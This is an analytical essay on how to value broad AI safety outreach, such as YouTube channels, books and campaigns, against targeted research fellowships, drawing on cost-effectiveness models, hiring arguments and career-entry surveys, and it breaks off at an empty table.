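# Broad AI safety outreach as a source of policy staff, operations talent, donors and public support

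## The case for outreach beyond recruiting researchers

Broad AI safety outreach communicates the risks of advanced artificial intelligence to a general audience through books, videos, podcasts and public campaigns. It reaches millions of people, very few of whom go on to do AI safety research. Its defenders would argue that researchers are only part of what the field needs. Getting governments to regulate AI requires staff who can draft a bill and voters who care whether it passes. Research organizations need donors, as well as staff to handle hiring, budgets and events. A large audience includes far more people who could fill one of these roles than people who could do research. An evaluator who counts only new researchers may therefore miss most of what a successful book or video does.

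AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Technical researchers study how to make systems do what their developers intend, and how to notice when they do not. Others work on governance, such as laws, standards and international agreements. They work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that this small field has roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These are one person's estimates, but if they are roughly right, non-technical work has grown much faster than technical research.

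Targeted recruitment programmes, such as fellowships, workshops and university groups, pick a small number of promising people, then train them or place them in jobs. They cost a lot per participant, but each participant has a fair chance of ending up in the field. Reaching someone with a video costs almost nothing, though very few viewers will enter the field. Targeted programmes produce non-researchers too. Christopher Clay, who came to the subject through a selective fellowship for pre-university students, described this in an August 2025 piece on routes into the field. He noted that many people now in policy work, advocacy or management first got in by being selected as researchers. An evaluator who credits a podcast with the policy staff it inspires should therefore credit research fellowships in the same way. Both deserve credit only for their counterfactual effect, meaning the difference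 from what would have happened without them.

### Four returns other than research

Policy staff are people who work on AI policy in legislatures, agencies, think tanks or advocacy groups, other than as researchers. A viewer who becomes convinced that the risk is real may apply for such a job, or may already have one, say on a committee's staff, and start spending more of her time on AI. She briefs a legislator or drafts an amendment, and some of her work ends up in law. The viewer who already has the job is easy to overlook because no AI safety organization hires her, so placement figures don't include her. The benefit is less certain for the viewer who applies, because someone else would usually have filled the post and might have done the same work.

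Operations staff run an organization's finance, hiring, events, programmes and administration, while fieldbuilders bring people into AI safety work, then connect and support them. The field calls non-research workers who can manage people, programmes or projects "generalists". For example, an events manager might watch a documentary, look for a way to help, and be hired by an AI safety organization. His work then frees researchers' time or lets the organization's programme take on more participants. This benefit depends on absorption, the share of suitable, interested people whom organizations put to use. Managers hesitate to take on inexperienced operations staff because they think bad operations can harm an organization, while a bad junior research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

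John Sherman's career shows how outreach can draw in people who aren't researchers, and how it can backfire. Transformer, an online publication that covers AI, told his story in April 2026 in *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Sherman had spent decades in television and video production and knew nothing about AI when he came across a 2023 article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. He is now president of the AI Risk Network and runs a second group that explains the risk to ordinary people. A count of research hires would leave out this work, and also the harm from an earlier job, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, made him its director of public engagement. The Center parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper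 reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said that he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

Outreach helps most directly through donors, because a reader gives money and an organization uses it to pay a salary. One wealthy reader can give more than thousands of small donors combined, so the average gift per reader is of little use to an evaluator. The recipient's tax status also limits how the money can be used. MIRI, the Berkeley institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, has said that its charitable status restricts its policy programmes, and it leaves some advocacy to groups with a different legal form.

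Outreach to voters takes the most steps to work. It has to change what people think about AI, then raise the issue's salience, meaning how much it weighs in their choices. Enough of them then have to write, call or vote accordingly for legislators to notice and act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) names three obstacles to the first step: people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle with information that has no personal reference point. On the last step, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that legislators treat a movement as a sign of the wider public mood and care little about the few thousand votes in the movement itself, so it has to look genuine.

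The number of people outreach must persuade depends on whether it is meant to produce staff, donors or public support. A dozen good hires can change a policy group and a single donor can fund a new one, but a dozen votes almost never change an election. Voting differently doesn't require people to change jobs or give money, though, so a message might change how they vote even if it is far too weak to change their careers.

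### Why research hires became the yardstick

Research hires, meaning people who take technical or policy research jobs in AI safety, are easy to count because a programme can ask its alumni where they work. The Center for AI Safety built cost-effectiveness models that measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies those models to several programmes and explicitly counts only benefits to technical research, even for a fellowship with broader aims. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* likewise works from the cost of each new researcher, which is a sensible measure for a camp that exists to produce researchers.

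Research also has the clearest markers of success. Clay described newcomers who see many research fellowships and conclude that research is the only way in. Thousands apply for the fellowships, while hardly anyone contacts an advocacy group unprompted. He attributed this partly to status. One person with long experience of hiring in the field disagreed, and thought that leadership and strategy probably carry the highest status, followed closely by government expertise. Their disagreement matters less than it seems, because the other roles lack a credential whatever their status. Employers know what it means to have finished MATS, a selective research fellowship, but have nothing comparable to look for when hiring an office manager.

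Both reasons rest on a view of what the problem was. According to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its 24 years on the technical question of how to build AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. Its outreach was therefore aimed at technical audiences, described in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* as "the sort of people who might do relevant technical work" (MIRI, 2024). Counting research hires is the right way to measure outreach with that purpose, but it became questionable when the purpose changed.

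### The older caution about mass outreach

Mass outreach had a poor reputation for years. Much of the reasoning came from effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, which supplied much of early AI safety's money and talent. The Centre for Effective Altruism set out its position in 2017 in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, which compares the spread of ideas to the children's game of telephone, where a whispered message changes as it passes down a line. It ranks channels by how many ideas they can carry and in what depth, whether the audience can respond, and whether the setting lets people change their minds. It rates long conversations highly on every criterion and political arguments on Twitter poorly.

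The stronger part of the argument draws on a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt that separates awareness of an idea from inclination towards it. Publicity that raises only awareness can win some supporters now but, under certain assumptions, reduce the number who could ever join, because people who dislike a garbled version of the idea stop listening. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* describes a resulting shift away from mass media and towards in-person contact and careful research writing.

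The careers adviser 80,000 Hours makes a more general case about harm in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. The organisation warns about "fragile fields", which have no settled reputation and no good way to tell success from failure, and suggests that AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends. First impressions stick in these fields because most people give a subject only a moment's attention and journalists draw on earlier coverage. The article also describes Nick Bostrom's "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten groups each estimate whether a risky project would do good. Even if their average estimate is right, the most optimistic group will go ahead, and everyone suffers the consequences.

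Both of these texts rely on the same example. Early effective altruists promoted "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job in order to donate. This drew headlines about joining Wall Street to save the world, and many people went on believing that earning to give was the movement's main advice. That did real harm, but it is a single case from a campaign about careers and charity, and neither text weighs the harm against the people those headlines brought in.

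Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the argument that AI could cause human extinction to general readers and, according to Transformer, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. For people who feared a race to build superintelligent AI, this was the worst kind of attention. Others feared panic. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder* reports a rough consensus among effective altruists that speaking bluntly to the public would cause "social havoc". Some also feared deadlock. In online discussions, sceptics of public campaigns contrasted American rules on mercury, which moved ahead with little public attention, with the political stalemate over carbon dioxide. But carbon may have become a public fight because cutting it would hurt many businesses and households. If so, the conflict caused the publicity, and AI regulation with real costs will cause a fight whether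 or not anyone campaigns for it.

Some people disputed this caution even then. Freitas-Groff (2017) argued in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* that confrontational outreach causes polarization but careful, friendly outreach need not. The Existential Risk Observatory, which began in Amsterdam in 2021 to inform the public debate, made an early version of the argument for returns beyond research. It predicted that awareness would bring in more talent, funding and institutes, raise the problem's priority, and make the field more diverse. The group also said it had checked social media responses to earlier articles and books and found no significant harm, but the check was informal and the group had a stake in the answer.

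The public's reaction in 2023 changed opinion on outreach the most. After the release of ChatGPT, MIRI found general audiences more receptive than it had expected. Yudkowsky's piece was TIME's most-read page for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI had meanwhile lost hope that technical work would finish in time, and it began to prioritize policy and communications over research. Its leaders wrote that such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan they knew of looked worse. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She expected more from technical arguments put to government advisers and company decision makers than from philosophical arguments put to the public.

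One reason for the field's past caution about outreach was that a video could spoil the public's first impression of AI risk. That reason no longer applies, because the public has already formed one. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?* makes this point, describes the past caution as "possibly too much so", and adds that new material can still replace an impression with a better or worse one. The worry about losing control of the message still fully applies.

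### The present disagreement

Clay counted more than twenty full-time fellowships, only three of them for non-researchers, and argued that this excludes people it shouldn't. Someone at the 94th percentile in research ability will fail to get a research fellowship but might be at the 99th percentile in government work or advocacy. He argued that this also affects hiring. In his example, an employer choosing a senior people manager prefers a former researcher to a trained manager who found AI safety in mid-career, because the employer sees the fellowship as proof of commitment.

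Some readers with hiring experience said they would choose the researcher, but for a different reason. They could teach a technical person to manage, but could not teach a manager enough of the technical subject to set priorities well. This is a serious argument for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but a much weaker one for finance, events or press work. Clay rated his confidence as medium after about thirty hours of research.

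His argument supports broad outreach only indirectly. If the field lacks managers and policy people, it could recruit them through selective programmes for those roles. Without such programmes, outreach might only increase the number of people who want to work in the field but can't find a job in it.

The Transformer essay bases its case for broad outreach on political power. It says that AI safety work "excluded the public by design" because its founders thought a small, clever group with access to executives and officials could manage the problem quietly, without setting off a race. According to the essay, the race happened anyway, and industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals have filled the space that safety advocates left empty. Its best argument comes from Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who says that Congress will legislate on AI one way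 or another and that the organized constituencies that turn up will shape the result. Advocates cannot match the industry's money, which is already going into the 2026 elections, so they need allies who worry about jobs, children, surveillance or data centres. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reaches a similar conclusion and proposes sending people to town halls, unions and churches.

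Others still favor relying on a small number of well-placed people. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, credits such insiders with helping to bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the safety requirements in the EU's AI Act. It also notes that these gains were fragile, since President Trump rescinded the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

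The best argument for staying narrow comes from Leicht, who argues that nobody yet knows which AI policies will work and that the right ones keep changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of training computation, would now have an unworkable demand and no easy way to drop it. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see the death toll, but nobody can see a fall in the risk of extinction. Members of an AI safety movement therefore have no shared measure to help them accept a change of course, and more popular causes can take the movement over. Leicht also thinks that sponsored activism would discredit support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a ban on state AI laws, which he believes happened because the opposition looked like a real grassroots revolt.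 He would rather fund groups with a narrow constituency, such as the youth organization Encode.

In April 2026 police arrested a twenty-year-old man over a firebomb attack on the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer concluded from the attack that frightened people need an organized, lawful outlet. But the man's reported link to PauseAI is also the kind of association that Leicht had warned about seven months earlier.

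Leicht's objections apply mainly to the benefit of voter support. They give no reason to doubt that a good podcast can help a research institute find an accountant. But they suggest that an evaluator cannot simply add up the four benefits of outreach, because a loud campaign that wins voters may also make it harder for policy staff to be heard.

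## How outreach is valued, and when counting research hires misleads

YouTube shows a channel's owner how many people watched a video and for how long, but not whether a viewer later took a policy job or began to donate. People who try to value outreach therefore start by measuring attention, then make assumptions about its value. Those assumptions can easily turn a measure of outreach back into a measure of research recruitment.

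### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), ranked YouTube channels by how much useful attention each one bought per dollar. Their model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so that donors can change the assumptions. Global health has a standard unit of benefit, the disability-adjusted life year, and they wanted something similar for AI safety. They began with video because the figures were the easiest to get, and proposed this unit:

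*quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm*

Dividing by cost gives a score per dollar. The first three terms together give minutes of attention. Abramovitch, who did the calculations, collected views and video lengths with a script. He assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average, unless the creator sent him real figures. His costs include creators' unpaid time at a market salary, because they could have spent that time on something else. He subtracts any money the channel earns from advertisements and sponsors.

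The three Q terms are judgements. Qa is the quality of the audience, and equals 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. Viewers count for more if they have more influence or money, or are at a turning point in their careers. He expected most channels to score between 1 and 10, though an audience made up solely of the US president might score a billion. Qf is the fidelity of the message, which covers how well the video gets its point across and how much the point matters. The average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, has a Qf of 1. If an evaluator would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles's, the other video has a Qf of 0.5.

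Qm measures how well the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. An evaluator might most want viewers to move into AI safety careers, and value a call to pause AI half as much. She would give a video about pausing 0.5 and a video urging companies to speed up −1.

In a hypothetical example, a 20-minute video costs $15,000 and gets 300,000 views, and viewers watch a third of it on average, for a total of 2 million minutes. With Qa at 4, Qf at 0.5 and Qm at 0.75, the multiplier is 1.5. That gives 3 million adjusted minutes, or 200 per dollar.

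Good channels scored between 150 and 300. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their content, scored highest, along with well-produced videos of five to thirty minutes. Long podcasts and short clips scored lower. Rational Animations had more views than any other channel on the list but came eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined. For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar would buy about 10 minutes of viewing if spent paying people the world's average income to watch, and about 8 if spent promoting an existing YouTube video or on a Super Bowl advertisement. Adjusting for the Super Bowl's richer audience raised its figure to 24.

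These comparisons make the channels look somewhat better than they should. The 8 minutes of YouTube promotion have no quality adjustment, while the channels' scores do. The list also includes only channels that survived, and one reader pointed out that a funder deciding whether to back new creators has to count those who failed. Finally, the scores are averages over everything a channel has spent, and Abramovitch acknowledged that this is different from what the next dollar would buy.

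Mox, a San Francisco venue, has already used these numbers to promote a programme. *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage" and offers twenty creators a paid three-month fellowship. The estimate came from people who already hoped to fund more video. Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform that had paid for some of the videos, and to his credit he opened the original analysis by saying that Manifund might run a fellowship of this kind.

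### Whose attention counts

The audience weight is the most relevant to whether outreach brings returns other than research. Abramovitch informally asked people to name AI safety communicators, and nearly everyone thought of Miles first. He added the weight because of those answers, and gave Miles 12 and Rational Animations 4.

Abramovitch explained his method in the replies to the forum edition of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. He had asked about fifty people. Four worked in AI safety, and he met most of the rest at Mox or at a social event called Taco Tuesday. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. He agreed that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety.

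He and Chen had also considered using viewers' incomes relative to the world average, which would give the average American about 7. They thought this was a decent approximation, but it didn't reflect their preference for reaching a poor computer science student at MIT over a mid-level property developer in Miami.

The student is the better prospect for research hires, but the developer is probably the better prospect for a donation, and their votes count equally. Choosing an audience weight therefore already involves judging which return matters. Someone who uses these scores to decide whether outreach has value beyond research has already assumed much of the answer. Abramovitch did invite readers to substitute their own weights, and the weights don't fully explain the rankings. Rational Animations comes eighth even without them because of how much it spent.

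Several creators also disputed the data. Michael Trazzi, who posts interview clips on TikTok, calculated a score of 389 for his clips, compared with 18 in the analysis. Abramovitch had estimated the minutes watched from view counts, and Trazzi said this estimate was ten times too low. They also disagreed about how many weeks of his unpaid work to include in the cost. Miles reported 121 to 144 million minutes watched, depending on whether his earliest videos count, compared with 32 million in the analysis, which had left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. He also thought he had received about $300,000 over the years, while the analysis listed his costs as $1 million. Chen replied that the larger figure was meant to include income Miles had given up. If Miles is right on both points, his channel was more than twelve times as cost-effective as the analysis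 estimated.

It is harder to settle whether a minute is the right unit than to correct errors like these. In another reply to *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Michael Dickens argued that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than her first, so the formula overrates long videos. He ranked the channels again by views per dollar, and then by a combined score (the geometric mean of views per dollar and minutes per dollar, each relative to the average channel). His figures use the original data, before Trazzi's and Miles's corrections.

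| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's clips move from near the bottom of the original ranking to first place if every view counts equally, whatever its length. Abramovitch defended counting minutes by asking when anyone had ever taken action because of a video under a minute long. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, noted that short clips earn between a tenth and a hundredth as much advertising revenue per view as long videos, which suggests that they have much less influence on what viewers do. But this evidence is about selling products, and a short clip might still work if it only has to make a voter slightly more worried.

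### Watching is not acting

The most serious objection to counting either views or minutes is that watching has value only if it leads to something else. One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity distributes. Nets are handed out to prevent malaria, whereas a year of healthy life is good in itself. Another commenter, lucia, wrote that the analysis measured consumption when it should measure change in the world. She sketched a chain from money and time to a finished video, then to reach, engagement, changed attitudes, changed behaviour and finally lower risk. Viewer-minutes measure only the early steps. She suggested asking whether a video had sent people to career advice sites, or surveying viewers afterwards. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos and so has a rival product to promote, thought a more accurate title would have asked about the cost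 per view.

The amount of attention a video gets can be a poor guide to how much action it prompts. Siliconversations, a small channel, made a video solely to get viewers to email their representatives. Trazzi reported that about 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every forty views. He had heard from the campaign group ControlAI that its own collaboration with the far larger Rational Animations produced many fewer. A ranking by emails would put Siliconversations near the top, but the original ranking left it out. Emails aren't the final goal either, but they are several steps closer to it than attention is.

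A commenter on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* estimated that *Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligent AI, earned about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar from its 507,000 views, assuming its $20,000 prize covered the cost. He didn't expect the film to produce any AI safety researchers, but he did expect it to widen the range of views people consider respectable. The film would score zero on a count of research hires and high on viewer-minutes per dollar, but neither measure shows whether it changed opinion.

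Abramovitch planned to extend the method to podcasts, books and articles, and then compare them all with research fellowships and lobbying. That would have put outreach and targeted recruitment on one scale, but it hasn't happened. In April 2026, a reader commenting on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* asked whether Manifund had published such work. Chen pointed to the YouTube analysis and said nothing else was in the pipeline, though he would love to see more.

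### What two successful videos cost

80,000 Hours has published unusually detailed figures for its video channel, AI in Context, which it launched in July 2025. The channel's first long video tells the story of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. The second covers what happened when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The costs and audiences below come from *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), with views as of December 2025. The last two rows convert the cost per hour using the post's suggested range for the value of watching.

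| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per hour, if worth 1/3 of an hour's reading | about $0.34 | about $1.20 |
| Cost per hour, if worth 1/300 of an hour's reading | about $34 | about $120 |

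The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. People watched both videos for a little over nine minutes per view. The second cost more than three times as much per hour of attention, although the same people made it in much the same way, so a funder shouldn't expect the next video to match the first. The cost estimates also depend on how staff time is valued. Abramovitch and Chen valued it lower and had put the first video at $126,000.

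The retrospective estimates that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading on the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are much less likely than readers to be in 80,000 Hours' target audience, and they pay less attention, but more of them would never have come across the material otherwise. 80,000 Hours recorded about 157,000 hours of reading on its website in 2024. The first video did as much good as three years of reading at that rate if the ratio is 1/3, or eleven days if it is 1/300.

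According to the retrospective, even the lowest value leaves video towards the cheaper end of the programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. As a rough check, the whole organization spent about $10.4 million in 2024 and recorded about 579,000 hours of engagement, or $18 an hour, which makes a video at $34 an hour look expensive. But much of that money pays for careers advice and a job board, whose benefits don't show up as hours of engagement, so the comparison can't show that the video is a bad buy.

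However, no single discount can be right for every kind of return, and the 1/300 discount mostly reflects the goal of getting people to change careers. Someone who watches for nine minutes and belongs to no target audience is unlikely to pursue a career in AI safety, so 1/300 may be generous. As a voter, though, she is worth as much as the website's most dedicated reader, and probably more, since that reader was already worried.

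The video team admitted in the discussion under the post that it had no end metric and didn't know how much impact it was having. It hoped to settle on a metric within a quarter or two. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), published in March, still described the video programme's results in views (more than three million by then for the second video) and praise from the popular YouTuber Hank Green. The same update measured the job board by placements, reporting about 181 new ones from a survey of 91 organizations. Placements are easy to trace because an applicant clicks on a vacancy and the employer can remember where she came from, but there is no similar record when someone watches a video and becomes a donor two years later.

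In an earlier case, 80,000 Hours (2025) spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube creators, and the results on average met or beat its expectations. An internal analysis then found that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising users cheaply enough, and 80,000 Hours cut annual marketing spending from about $3 million to $1 million. This is good evidence that reaching a large audience cheaply does not necessarily lead people into the careers 80,000 Hours recommends. It has no bearing on donors or voters, since "promising" here meant people who might take up those careers.

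View counts have also become harder to compare. CreatorDB (2026), a company that analyses online creators, reported that from 24 August 2026 YouTube would count a view as soon as a video starts to play. According to MediaPost, the earlier count depended on viewers staying. A video released this autumn can therefore look more popular than one from 2025 that held just as much attention. Hours watched don't have this problem, but an evaluator who estimates them by multiplying the new view counts by a fixed 33% will get too high a figure.

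### A model that counts every return

A better valuation starts from what people do after watching. For each kind of worker that outreach might produce (researchers, policy staff, operations staff, fieldbuilders), it multiplies five numbers:

*people reached × conversion × counterfactual share × absorption × value per person*

Conversion is the share of the audience who go on to seek that kind of work and could do it well. The counterfactual share is the share of those people who would not have done so anyway, and absorption is the share whom organizations then put to use. Value per person is how much more one of them adds than whoever would otherwise have held the post, measured in research hires. The evaluator adds up the results for every kind of worker, adds donations and a term for public support, subtracts harms, and divides by cost.

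Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video reaches 2 million people and one in 100,000 goes on to look for a policy job. Of those twenty people, ten would have found the subject without the video. Organizations hire one in five of the other ten. If each of these two hires is worth 1.5 research hires, the video's return through policy staff is equivalent to three research hires.

A view count helps with only the first of the five numbers. If each of the other four could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 81 when all the errors push it in the same direction. When the errors are independent, a typical error is nearer to a factor of nine. The 80,000 Hours estimate runs from 1/300 to 1/3, a factor of 100, which is wide enough to reflect how little anyone knows.

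The same formula applies to a fellowship. It reaches a few hundred applicants and converts a large share of them, and its organisers know more about who gets hired. Its counterfactual share may be lower, because people admitted to selective programmes were often already likely to enter the field.

The formula can mislead in two ways even when every number in it is accurate. The first is double counting. Suppose someone applies to a fellowship because of a video, then gets a job because of the fellowship. She needed both to get the job, so each can be credited with a whole hire, and adding those credits counts her twice. Because the two work together, cutting outreach would also lower the return on fellowships, and cutting fellowships would lower the return on outreach.

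The other mistake is to treat absorption as fixed. If there are ten suitable posts and outreach raises the number of good candidates from twenty to forty, absorption falls from a half to a quarter. The field still gains ten workers, though they may be slightly better. An evaluator who applies last year's absorption rate to this year's forty candidates will count twenty new workers instead of ten.

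The viewer-minute formula needs a separate term for harm. It accounts for harm mainly through a negative value for the message, and Abramovitch suggested ignoring the possibility of a negative audience weight. But a video with an excellent message can still give opponents a clip to use against the whole field, and the damage isn't necessarily proportional to the minutes watched.

### When the ranking changes

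Counting only research hires always undervalues an activity that does other good. But the count may still rank two activities correctly, and a funder choosing between them needs only the ranking.

Let R be the research value that an activity produces per dollar, and let k be the ratio of its other returns, net of harms, to that research value. The other returns are then worth kR, and the total is R + kR, or R(1 + k). With B for broad outreach and T for targeted recruitment, outreach is the better use of money only if

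*R_B(1 + k_B) > R_T(1 + k_T)*

Dividing both sides by R_B(1 + k_T) gives a more useful form for cases where the targeted programme is ahead on research:

*(1 + k_B) / (1 + k_T) > R_T / R_B*

The right-hand side is the targeted programme's lead on research alone. The left-hand side is how much more outreach gains from the full count than the programme does. If k is the same for both, the left-hand side is 1 and the ranking stays the same, however large the other returns are. For example, if each activity produces ten times as much value outside research as within it, counting only research hires misses ten elevenths of each one's value but still ranks them correctly.

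Research fellowships also produce policy staff and organizers, so defenders of outreach need to show that videos produce enough more of them per researcher to offset the fellowships' lead in research hires. A project like *Writing Doom* may produce no researchers, in which case the ratio k is undefined and the evaluator has to compare the totals directly.

The numbers in this worked example are all invented and only illustrate how the comparison works. A funder can spend the same sum on outreach or on a fellowship. The table shows how many extra suitable people each would bring in, assuming organizations hire all of them.

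| | Value of one hire | Outreach: people | Outreach: value | Fellowship: people | Fellowship: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy staff | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Operations staff | 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Total | | 4 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.11 |

The fellowship scores three times as high as outreach on research alone, but outreach scores higher on the full count, by 4.9 to 4.11. Outreach's k is 3.9 and the fellowship's is 0.37, so the left-hand side of the condition is about 3.6, just above the fellowship's threefold lead on research.

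This result depends heavily on how many candidates find jobs. If organizations hire only half of the policy and operations candidates whom outreach brings in, outreach's total falls to 2.95, well below the fellowship's. To match the fellowship, outreach needs organizations to hire about 80% of these candidates, assuming that all of the fellowship's own non-researchers find work, perhaps because employers trust the credential. If both groups are hired at the same rate, outreach needs a rate of about 72%. Either rate would be hard to reach in a field that has many more applicants than posts. Estimating the actual rate requires evidence on hiring.

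The comparison also depends on how much each job is valued. With everything else as in the table, outreach stays ahead as long as an operations hire is worth more than about 0.74 of a research hire. People who think a good office manager frees up most of a researcher's time will easily accept that, but people who think a competent replacement is always available won't, because a hire's value is measured relative to whoever would otherwise have done the job.

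Donations can reverse these comparisons. With absorption at a half, outreach trails by 1.16 research hires, so a gift that funds slightly more than one extra researcher would close the gap. But large gifts are rare. Suppose one campaign in a hundred reaches a donor whose money does as much good as a hundred research hires. Donations then add an average of one hire's worth of value per campaign, even though 99 in 100 campaigns gain nothing from them. Someone reviewing a single campaign will almost certainly find no large donor, and will undervalue campaigns of that kind if they conclude that the donation term is zero.

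### Why public support does not add up person by person

The value of staff and donations can be roughly added up, because a second accountant is useful whether or not there is a third. A bill, however, passes only if it gets enough votes. Suppose it needs 51 and has 46. If a campaign wins over four legislators, the bill is still one vote short. If another group then wins over one more, the bill passes, and all five were necessary. Giving every persuaded legislator or voter a fixed value would credit the first campaign with four fifths of a law while the bill still lacked the votes to pass, and would keep crediting new supporters after it had enough.

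It makes more sense to value public support as the worth of the law multiplied by the change in the probability that it passes. A campaign that raises a bill's chances from 40% to 45% is worth 5% of the law's value. If persuading the same number of people raised a hopeless bill's chances from 1% to 1.1%, the campaign would be worth a fiftieth as much for a law of equal value. Where supporters live also affects a bill's chances. A hundred thousand new supporters spread evenly across America's 435 congressional districts come to about 230 in each, which few representatives would notice, while the same number in five closely fought districts would come to 20,000 in each.

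This term can easily outweigh the others. Suppose a good AI law is worth as much as a thousand research hires (again an invented figure). Raising its chances by one percentage point is then worth ten hires, more than twice the total for either activity in the worked example. A backlash that lowers the chances by one point does equal harm. Two evaluators could agree about every hire and still rank outreach and fellowships in opposite orders, because one thinks a campaign helps the bill by a point and the other thinks it hurts by a point. Experiments can measure whether a message changes what people think, but there are several steps between a change in opinion and a change in the probability that a bill passes. If Leicht is right that nobody yet knows which AI policies will work, the value of passing one is also uncertain, and could be negative.

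An evaluator also can't value public support separately from policy staff. A bill needs someone to draft it and enough legislators willing to vote for it, and either is worth little without the other. A fellowship that places a capable drafter on a committee's staff and a campaign that makes voters care about AI therefore each achieve more if the other has already succeeded.

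## Surveys of how people entered AI safety work

Surveys ask people who already work on AI safety how they got there, which audience figures for a book or video can't show. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, ran such surveys in 2020 and 2023, when it was called Open Philanthropy, to find out which of its grants had worked.

### What the funder asked

Asya Bergal published the 2023 results in March 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post meant to persuade more people to work on recruitment and training. Her team at Coefficient Giving funds that work and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team had surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and recruitment organizations, and promising people early in their careers.

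Respondents listed, in their own words, the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path, and some gave answers like "my partner". University groups were the most common answer, named by 82 people (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing (11%). 60% named at least one programme or organization that Bergal's team was funding.

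80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites that last figure, as "over 60%", to show that fieldbuilding works. The figure is little help in choosing between broad outreach and targeted recruitment, because the team funds both. One of its grantees is 80,000 Hours itself, which makes a public podcast and also advises people one to one. People who named a programme might also have ended up doing the same work without it.

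The 2020 survey was smaller and more selective, with 217 replies from people the funder invited because it or its advisers considered their careers especially promising. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reported how respondents divided the credit among 34 organizations, bodies of writing, groups and forums. Organizations got 60–70% of the impact, written work and other content got 20–30%, and groups and forums got 10–20%. A separate measure also counted conversations with particular people, which got about 30%, while content got about 15%.

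### Where 80,000 Hours and the books belong

Bergal didn't divide her list into broad and targeted influences, but her counts make it possible to try. The influences in her table received 426 mentions in total, and one person could mention several.

Seven authors clearly wrote for a general audience: Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Will MacAskill, Peter Singer, Scott Alexander and Holden Karnofsky (Cold Takes). Together they received 106 mentions. University groups, conferences, and various courses, camps and fellowships received 160. The remaining 160 went to 80,000 Hours, online forums, funders, research institutes and an entry labelled only "Broad group", all of which are hard to place in either category. The table shows how the totals change when these doubtful cases are reclassified.

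| How the doubtful cases are sorted | Broad | Targeted | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
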